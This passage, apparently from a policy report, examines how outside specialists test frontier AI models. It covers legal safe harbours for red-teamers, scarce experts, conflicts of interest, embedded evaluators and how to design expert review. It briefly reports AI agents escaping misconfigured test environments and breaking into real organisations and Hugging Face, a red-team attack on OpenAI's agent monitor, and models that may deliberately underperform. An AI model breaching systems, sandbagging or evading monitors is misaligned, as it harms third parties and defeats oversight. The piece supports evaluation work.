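A researcher who tests a model's safeguards without the developer's permission behaves much like an attacker. She may have to ask for something the terms of service prohibit and keep rewording the request until the model complies. The company can't easily determine her motives through its monitoring systems, so it may close her account mid-study.

She may also worry about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the department's policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers a researcher who persuades a chatbot to give advice about weapons. It also does not stop a company from suing her.

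In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing findings. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from suspension. One way to do this is to let independent bodies such as universities vouch for them, so that a company can't simply exclude its critics.

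An attacker could pose as a researcher to claim safe-harbour protection. Requiring people to register beforehand and report their findings privately would deter some impostors, but it would also exclude researchers who can't get an institution to vouch for them. However, a company offering a safe harbour can leave the model's safeguards on and promise only not to punish a qualifying researcher who gets past them.

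Longpre and colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), calling for a standard form for reporting flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher tells only the first company, the others remain exposed, but publishing immediately would also inform attackers.

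NIST's January 2025 draft includes much of the 2024 proposal. It recommends that developers publish a safe-harbour policy, promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts, and consider giving vetted researchers models with fewer safeguards.

The protections developers have publicised mostly cover testers they have chosen. OpenAI switched off its account bans for the UK institute, effectively giving one government partner a technical safe harbour. In 2025, OpenAI selected the participants in its bio bounty and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. When Anthropic expanded its bounty for ways round its safeguards in 2024, the programme was initially invitation-only. These arrangements protect the chosen researchers and get serious flaws to the company quickly, but they do little for a scientist who applies and is turned down, or who thinks the public should know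 what she found.

Even a generous safe harbour covers only what the company has the power to forgive. The company can promise not to sue a researcher or close her account, but it can't authorise her to make illegal images or disclose classified information. It also can't give permission on behalf of others. If she tests an AI agent and it breaks into another company's website, that company can still sue.

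## Shortage of specialists, limited access and conflicts of interest

Even when the law and the developer allow a virologist to test a model, she may get only a week with it. The developer has usually chosen her, picked the version she tests and kept the right to read her draft before publication. Most of these limits come from money, staffing and bargaining power.

### Too few people

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes outside testing practices that its members use or are considering. The report says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. It calls people who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity "a rare combination", the same phrase Anthropic used about nuclear security in its job listing.

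Response rates give a rough idea of how hard domain experts are to recruit. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for its risk study and only nine agreed to take part, though some of the others may have been busy.

Demand for specialists adds up quickly. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each release needs three virologists for five days. That is 300 days of work a year. If only ten virologists are suitable, each would have to do six weeks of testing a year on top of her regular job. Testing each model for two weeks instead of one would take up nearly a quarter of her working year.

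Because specialists are scarce, the same few groups do several jobs. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test and has tested several OpenAI models before release. It also helped develop several of the automated tests Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's short summary, *SecureBio*. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If that chapter relies on tests SecureBio helped to write, SecureBio is partly checking its own work. A reviewer who had not worked on the tests would be more independent, but would probably know less about how they go wrong.

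Developers also hire from the same small group of specialists. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, lead author of the study that found large gains for novices at a computer, was at Scale AI at the time. He has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A move like this improves a developer's internal testing but leaves one fewer outside specialist to check the developer.

Governments compete for these specialists with very different budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British figure does not appear to be for a single year, so the annual gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but still large. In October, the British government announced a further £120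 million for its institute.

Ahmad and colleagues also warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can harm testers' mental health, and they suggest psychological support, informed consent and fair pay. Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse and other violence to help OpenAI build a safety filter. Some told the magazine that the material had left them traumatised. These workers were not specialists, but a child-protection expert who tests a model may read similar text. A developer can rotate testers to limit each person's exposure, but it then needs more testers.

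Small developers have the same risks to assess but less money, and they have less to offer evaluators. An evaluator with time for only one project may prefer a famous company's next model because the results will matter to more people. The resulting gap in coverage matters because a small company can release an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

### Less time than the work takes

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4. By April 2025, it was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

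Testers' own reports support the newspaper's account. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI models, received an early version of GPT-4.5 about a week before its release in February 2025. METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 that spring "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5 in 2026.

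OpenAI's point about automation is fair for benchmarks but doesn't help much with expert red-teaming. SecureBio's biologists spent 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5, enough time for about 132 answers at ten minutes each. Even if every question had been independent and none of the answers had been dangerous, the rule of three would only have put the rate of dangerous answers below about 2.3 per cent.

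Short deadlines affect biological tests most. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". A trial as long as Active Site's would take up most of the roughly two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

Testers could start earlier, but then they would test a less finished model. To reduce this problem, they could do the slow work early and repeat a small part of it on the final model. The developer would then have to give them access twice, and delay the release if the second round finds a problem.

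### What testers need and what they receive

Testers need a helpful-only version of the model, like the one SecureBio had for Astra, and a usage limit high enough to let them repeat their questions. Seeing earlier test results also helps. If the developer's own tests showed a sudden improvement in one area of virology, a virologist should probably start there.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this. It says that a version of the model with limited safety training may help in some assessments. Anyone trying to replicate a developer's results may also need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum says is often difficult to achieve. It says assessors should generally receive "only the minimum information necessary", so that training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay secret. Weights are valuable to thieves,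 who may find a tester's laptop easier to break into than a developer's data centre.

Developers have sometimes given outside experts much more access than a chat window. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company supplied unpublished internal documents, answered written questions and made key employees available for interview. METR also describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That exercise concerned AI agents misbehaving inside the company rather than outsiders misusing a model, but it suggests that two people with good access can learn a lot in three weeks.

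In October 2026, METR went beyond the Forum's minimum by proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. The two sides disagree mainly about information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to risk. For example, a training method might explain why a model suddenly became better at laboratory planning. Knowing the method would help competitors as well as anyone trying to predict whether the next model will cross a threshold.

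Little is publicly known about how often testers get what they need. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which outside groups had tested their models. OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The form also let companies say they had used outside testers without naming them, which would prevent readers from judging the testers' expertise or independence.

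### Who chooses, pays and edits

AI developers choose their outside evaluators and often pay them. The evaluations can still be honest, but readers have good reason to ask about the contracts. OpenAI says it offers payment to all outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. This rules out the crudest conflict of interest, but a contractor who hopes for work on the next model still has a reason to please the developer.

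METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model credits and still depends on developers for access. An evaluator with early access can publish while public interest is high. The UK's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. An organisation that lost such access would lose much of its influence, whether or not it had taken developers' money.

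An investment can create a stronger conflict of interest than a fee. The Irish Times names Red Queen Bio as an outside evaluator that AI companies work with. In November 2025, Red Queen Bio announced that OpenAI had led a $15 million investment in it. OpenAI profits if the company does well, so Red Queen Bio's findings on OpenAI's models should not count as independent, even if its scientists are excellent.

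Confidentiality terms determine how much of the assessors' work anyone else sees. OpenAI's agreements allow assessors to publish, but OpenAI reviews their drafts, according to a summary of the terms by Stan Ventures, a marketing company. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Checking for trade secrets is reasonable, but requiring approval from communications staff is harder to defend, because their job is to protect the company's image.

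Evaluators also have their own secrecy rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and its policy covers funding and relationships with developers as well as access to unreleased models. The rules probably help METR gain access, but they can also keep the public from learning about relationships that might bias METR.

Employees who deal with outside evaluators may risk losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, employees who saw the firings may now tell evaluators less.

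Nobody has found a good way to fund this work. The Forum says the field needs sustainable funding but doesn't propose a source. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but government testers answer to politicians, and publicly funded evaluators would still need developers to give them access to the model.

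The developer also decides what to do with the findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Policies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. The study scored written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. But when a company ignores a specialist's advice, the specialist can rarely point to a rule the company has broken.

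### A review with a published result

OpenAI's release of two open-weight models in August 2025 is one of the few cases where outsiders can trace what happened to specialists' advice. Because open-weight models can't be withdrawn once released, OpenAI first trained a version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, then tested whether that version reached the company's High threshold.

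Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they saw a draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data and testing set-up, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

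| Reviewers' label | Recommendations | OpenAI acted on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Other | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Some of the changes affected the evidence. OpenAI added a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, with questions that could not have been in the model's training data, and replaced an out-of-date virology test. Other changes made the paper clearer, for example about the money and skill an attacker was assumed to have.

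OpenAI also explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to drop a set of questions about laboratory protocols because some contained errors. OpenAI estimated that about 5 per cent of the questions were affected and kept the set, arguing that dropping it would lose an important signal. The decision seems reasonable, and readers can judge it for themselves because they can see both the recommendation and the reply.

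OpenAI concluded that even the deliberately dangerous version fell short of High, and it released the models. The published record doesn't show that the reviewers changed that decision, or that any of their recommendations could have. They reviewed the method but did not run the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this kind of review can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the evaluation. If a model is open-weight, outsiders can repeat the work after release, but by then it is too late to stop the model from spreading.

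### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will operate as an independent non-profit. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in non-cash support. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the lab can spend the credits on the companies' own models.

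Companies supply up to two-thirds of the lab's resources by headline value. This overstates their financial influence, because the government's share will presumably pay most of the salaries and laboratory costs, which credits can't cover. Providing £100 of credits also costs a developer less than £100 if its prices include a profit. The greater risk is that scientists will come to depend on the companies' products. Those who build a disease-detection system around Claude or ChatGPT, with years of free use, will find it expensive to switch and may hesitate to criticise the supplier.

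How much this matters depends on the lab's work. Its first projects will be early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, which don't require it to evaluate its donors. Hindustan Times describes a second purpose, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. If the lab starts judging whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are dangerous, the credits will create a direct conflict of interest. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee but has not yet published the details.

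People as well as money connect the two sides. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was the prime minister's AI adviser until June 2025. Mixed funding also exists outside biosecurity. The UK government lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the supporters of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended.

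### When a test reaches real organisations

Outside testers can also cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Irregular, the contractor that also tested Astra for OpenAI, ran some of them. The test environments should have been sealed off, but configuration errors let the models reach the open internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

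None of the organisations had agreed to take part. A contractor hired for such a test may build the environment while the developer supplies the model, and each may assume that the other has checked the connection between the two. The contract can assign that check to one party and require someone to watch the test and stop it if necessary. Supervising the test requires network engineers, even if the contractor is skilled at attacking computers.

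Bringing the work in-house would not remove the danger. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation. METR and Redwood Research investigated that attack, and METR's workload now also includes investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The halt was sensible while the faults remained, but it left the company with less outside evidence about how dangerous its models were, at a time when they were among the most capable in the world at hacking.

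### Legal duties and their exceptions

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside specialists. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test their models for serious risks. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the field of risk, skill in testing models and adequate information security. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to evaluate most risks, about four times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

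The Code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. This saves specialists' time, though the developer makes the comparison itself. The second is when the developer has searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

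The second exception is hard to avoid, since a law can't create more virologists, but it means the shortage of specialists directly weakens the duty. The exception also gives developers little reason to help train more specialists. Small companies can ask the EU's AI Office for support.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. A company that involved none can comply by saying so. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

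Other state bills have gone further. Illinois lawmakers have taken up outside auditing in SB 315. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits. But the certifiers would have competed for developers' business, and a lenient one might have attracted more of it. California's AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct.

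### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

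Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule that would exclude Accenture.

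In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also says that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says that norms for embedded assessment are not yet standardised.

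| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm staff statements that Apollo can't establish independently |
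| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest recent training run of one kind | Not described in the announcement Mowshowitz quotes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

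METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but they cannot see customer data or the design of the models. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

A separate METR study of how fast Anthropic is developing AI shows how redaction can limit outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR was free to reach its own conclusions but that the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed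 up as well.

The new access has so far gone mostly to people who study whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. None of OpenAI's four agreements centres on biological, chemical or cyber misuse. At Anthropic, SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and can't publish without permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once it has finished its review.

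## When to call on specialists and how to arrange their work

Specialists are scarce and may get only a week with a model, so a developer has to choose which questions to give them and which to answer with software. The main methods suit different questions and fail in different ways.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost and time | Repeatability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Is this answer, test or conclusion sound? | Minutes per answer, days or weeks in total | Fair, with a written rubric | Misjudging what other people could do with an answer |
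| Expert red-teaming | What harmful help can a skilled, persistent user get? | Days to months of specialists' time | Poor, because each question depends on the last answer | Missing a weakness nobody thought to look for |
| Automated evaluation | How does the model score on the same tasks as other models? | Hours or days, and cheap once the test exists | Good | Mistaking written knowledge for practical ability |
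| Uplift trial | How much better do people perform with the model? | Weeks to months, and the most expensive | Poor, because few organisations can afford a second trial | Having too few participants, or finishing after newer models appear |

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers can compare a new model with older ones within days, mostly with automated benchmarks. Near a threshold, testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a large part of an attack, which may involve an uplift trial, is "extremely resource intensive". The Forum suggests doing this periodically and applying the results to similar models, instead of repeating it for every release.

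### When to consult them

Specialists are first useful before training, when a developer writes its threat profiles. NIST recommends drawing on real data, case studies or expert opinion. It also suggests letting experts experiment freely with partly trained versions of the model to find misuses the developer hasn't considered. A mistake in the profiles affects every later test. If the profile describes only a lone beginner, the developer will recruit beginners for its trials and may never learn how much the model helps a trained chemist. NIST considers detailed chemical and biological profiles necessary mainly for models that may give malicious actors more help than they can already get. For other models, a comparison with similar ones already in use is usually enough.

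Specialists should also review a test before anyone runs it, because it may measure the wrong skill. Questions about pathogens may measure ordinary microbiology, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the design can still change. At that stage, a virologist can replace a question she objects to, instead of only being able to cast doubt on the score once the results are in.

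Once there are results, specialists are most useful when a score is close to the level that would change the developer's decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards at a score of 60, and its model scores 57 with a margin of error of four points. The true score could be 60 or higher, so it's unclear whether the model needs the safeguards, whereas a score of 30 probably would have settled the question. Surprisingly low scores also deserve attention, because the test may have been set up badly or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

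A new ability or tool can increase the risk without raising benchmark scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. But a model that can run software may be more useful than its written answers suggest. NIST reports that in pilot studies by the American and British institutes, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use specialist biology software. The beginner with the drifting pH probe might also get better advice from a model that could look at a photograph of the probe.

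The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking subject specialists whether a new ability meaningfully changes the risk. It says that basic computer use and the capacity to read longer documents, for example, may need no extra testing if they add little to what an attacker can already do. One conversation with a specialist may be enough to decide this, without a full testing campaign.

If a developer decides that its model is dangerous but well protected, it needs specialists to try to get past its safeguards. NIST recommends getting evidence that safeguards work before relying on them. A practitioner is useful for this testing because she can ask for harmful help in ordinary technical language, while a layperson might use obvious words that a filter catches.

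OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes testing safeguards from judging a model's ability, which it calls "subject-matter expert probing". For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists worked through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model, then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and a novice. The scores for experts are probably more reliable, because virologists greatly overestimated how well the novices would do in Active Site's laboratory trial.

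A developer should also set dates for repeating its tests, even if the model hasn't changed. Users often find better ways of prompting a model in the months after its release, so the Forum suggests treating some results as valid for a limited time.

### The staged rule and how it fails

NIST recommends that developers test in stages, starting with automated or other inexpensive tests, which may indicate that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk, developers move on to more expensive and precise tests.

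This works only when the cheap test is clearly easier than the harmful act. For example, finding a security flaw in ten lines of code is easier than finding one in an operating system. NIST warns that an alarming result on a cheap benchmark may not hold up under more realistic conditions.

Developers can also save money by comparing their model with one that others have studied closely. Suppose a laboratory trial has found that model A helps people make a virus. If model B scores much lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, its developer might conclude, without running another trial, that B's risk is manageable. NIST considers this especially valuable for organisations with limited resources.

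A model can score low on a cheap test and still be dangerous. It may have refused to answer, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly. The test may also cover a different obstacle from the ones the model could help an attacker overcome. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a model that fails a test of coming up with ideas for new biological threats might still help with other parts of the work. An attacker can also use one model for ideas and another for practical details to get past obstacles that neither model could remove alone.

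Each stage of testing is another chance to miss a dangerous model. If cheap tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and specialists recognise 80 per cent of those they are sent, the whole procedure catches only 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8). The first stage should therefore err on the side of sending specialists too many models. The Forum says that developers may choose to do this because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

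In biology, cheap written tests can no longer show that the leading models lack dangerous abilities, because these models outscore experts. Under the staged rule, every new leading model must then go through the expensive stage, where a trial may take months and a safe stand-in may not exist. NIST advises caution when chemical and biological results conflict, and caution also makes sense when there are no adequate results. A developer can apply the safeguards as if the model had the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did when it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1.

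### When specialists add little

A developer usually doesn't need a new panel for a model that is clearly weaker than one specialists have already examined and that will have equally good safeguards. The tests used to compare the two models must be hard enough to separate weak models from strong ones. A model can also look average on general tests even if it has improved in one dangerous area, so a specialist should check the developer's choice of tests.

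Specialists also add little when their answer couldn't change the decision. If a developer has already decided to apply its strictest safeguards, a virologist would do more good by trying to get past them than by arguing over whether the model is just above or just below the threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings about an early version of a model may be useless once the developer improves it or adds safeguards. A specialist can still use an early version to look for unexpected risks, but she should not spend days measuring how often it refuses requests if the developer is about to retrain it.

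Some work requires equipment that specialists don't have. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss tests rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the computing infrastructure and technical skill to run them.

### Designing the review

A question for a panel is better if it specifies the user, the task, the version of the model and what the model is being compared with. For example, would a biology graduate with no laboratory training make fewer serious mistakes in a particular harmless procedure with this version of the model than with a search engine? "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague, because two specialists could agree about every fact and still answer it differently.

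A panel answering this question needs someone who carries out the procedure and someone who teaches it to beginners. It would also need an investigator if the question covered buying materials or avoiding the police. NIST suggests considering separate expert teams for different routes to chemical or biological harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends that, where scientists disagree about a risk, evaluators include a range of views and openly discuss what to compare the model with.

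The panel may also need people who understand the software, as the US government team that tested ChatGPT Agent did. According to OpenAI, early access helped that team learn how the system worked before attacking the released version.

The developer should record which version of the model the panel tested, which safeguards were active, which tools were available, how many hours the panel had and any earlier results it saw. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether "we found nothing dangerous" came from two weeks of skilled work or an afternoon with a model that refused every request.

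To limit anchoring, specialists should grade the answers alone before discussing them. The developer should keep both the original and the revised grades. If the grades differ widely at first but agree after discussion, a reader will want to know whether someone presented new evidence or was just persuasive.

NIST recommends that graders generally work blind. A developer can mix the new model's answers with an older model's and with notes compiled from a web search, then remove the labels. If the specialists rate the search notes as highly as the new model's answers, the model probably adds little for that task. If they rate the new model well above the old one, the risk may have grown since the last release. Blinding won't be perfect, because some specialists will recognise a chatbot's style.

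A written rubric helps graders apply the same standards. NIST describes rubrics that cover accuracy, completeness and feasibility, often with partial credit. Rubrics also need a rule for mistakes that ruin the result, such as the bad advice about storing the pH probe.

The developer should decide in advance which results would change its plans. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, which makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit the results. It adds that this may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover design flaws only after testing begins. A developer can allow changes but record the date and reason for each one.

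The final report should describe disagreements as well as the average grade. Suppose four of five specialists rate a plan impractical and the fifth rates it dangerous because she knows of a supplier the others have never heard of. The average risk rating would be low, but her information might be the panel's most important finding. NIST recommends noting where experts agree and disagree.

Specialists also need a right of reply if they believe the developer has misdescribed their work. Their contracts may prevent them from replying. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published, even the assessor's work product counts as confidential information. A contract could let each specialist add a short statement to the developer's published summary, with redactions only for dangerous details or genuine trade secrets. The developer should be able to reply too, since specialists sometimes misunderstand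 how a model works.

Someone at the company must then respond to the findings. The Forum describes decision-makers who have the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for accepting any remaining risk. They should be separate from the people who run the tests, so that testers can report bad news without having to defend a launch date. The company should name one decision-maker before the review starts, because teams that share responsibility can each assume that another has dealt with the problem. It should also require a written response to each serious finding.

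### Assembling a red team

NIST recommends choosing red-teamers for their ability to succeed at the task. It lists relevant expertise, independence from the developer, varied perspectives and no incentive to fail. It also recommends giving the team a clear goal, an incentive to achieve it and a measure of success.

The next step is to compare the team with the attacker in the threat profile. A criminal group might have a year, while the red team has two weeks. NIST suggests compensating for such gaps by giving the team more resources or better access to the model, or by dividing a complex task into parts. The team should also know at least as much about the model and its safeguards as an attacker could find out.

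If the team works on a substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. Otherwise the team may fail at something an attacker would never need to do.

NIST recommends finding the lowest level of access that lets the team succeed. If the team succeeds only with direct control of the model's weights, the problem is serious for an open-weight release but less urgent for a model available only through a company's website. If the team succeeds through the ordinary website, any customer might be able to do the same.

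NIST also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability where appropriate. The developer should do this in writing before testing begins, and check whether the team needs permission from anyone else. The developer's record of the exercise should include the team's interpretation of the result, because a team that failed may believe it would have succeeded with three more days.

### A plan for 10,000 answers

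Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers from a new model, and a grader model flags 300 of them as dangerous. Two specialists each read all 300 flagged answers and a random 300 of the other 9,700. At ten minutes an answer, each specialist would need 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. At $300 an hour, the pair's 200 hours would cost $60,000. A developer that needed the results within one week would have to hire five specialists.

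The developer shuffles the 600 answers so that the specialists can't tell which ones the grader flagged. Their grades might look like this:

| | Answers in group | Answers read | Both say dangerous | They disagree | Both say harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by grader | 300 | 300 | 45 | 15 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The second row shows no dangerous answers in 300, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 per cent. At that rate, the grader could have missed about 97 dangerous answers out of 9,700. Leaving aside the disputed ones, it would then have caught 45 out of 142, or 32 per cent. The sample is therefore consistent both with a grader that catches every dangerous answer and with one that misses about two-thirds of them.

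The developer should begin with the 45 answers it knows about. If the safeguards were on, they failed 45 times, so the developer should find out what the requests have in common, fix the safeguards and run all the requests again. If the safeguards were off, the answers are evidence of the model's ability, and the decision-maker has to consider them when judging whether the model has reached a threshold. The specialists should then discuss the 15 disputed answers and bring in a third specialist if they still disagree.

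The right response to the possible 97 depends on the harm. A developer might accept that rate for clumsy fraud messages that a bank's own checks would stop, but shouldn't accept it for answers that could help someone make a dangerous virus, because an attacker can keep asking.

Lowering the limit by reading more answers takes a lot of time. To bring it down to about ten, the specialists would have to read around 2,500 of the unflagged answers and find nothing dangerous. That would take two people about 840 hours in total, compared with the 100 hours they spent on the first 300.

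The two specialists could get more from the original 100 hours by each reading a different set of 300 unflagged answers. If they found nothing dangerous, the result would cover 600 answers and the limit would fall from 97 to about 48. Nobody would check either reader's work, but even if each specialist overlooked one dangerous answer in five, the limit would be about 61, compared with about 101 if both read the same 300 and made independent mistakes. A sensible compromise is for both to read a small number of the same answers, to check that they apply the rubric in the same way, and to divide up the rest.

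The developer could also have specialists check the answers the grader is most likely to have misjudged, such as those it almost flagged or those on subjects that produced many of the 45. This is a good way to find missed answers, but finding none would barely lower the overall limit, because the specialists would have learned nothing new about the thousands of other answers.

If the specialists had found one dangerous answer in the random sample, the best estimate would have been about 32 missed answers in the whole group, with an upper limit of about 150. The developer should then work out why the grader passed that answer, rewrite the grader's instructions and regrade all 10,000 answers. The specialists would need a new random sample to check the revised grader.

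These figures cover only the requests the developer included. If all 10,000 answers came from single questions, the plan can't show what the model would reveal in a long conversation, and the developer would need red-teaming to find out.

### Reviewing every release or waiting for a trigger

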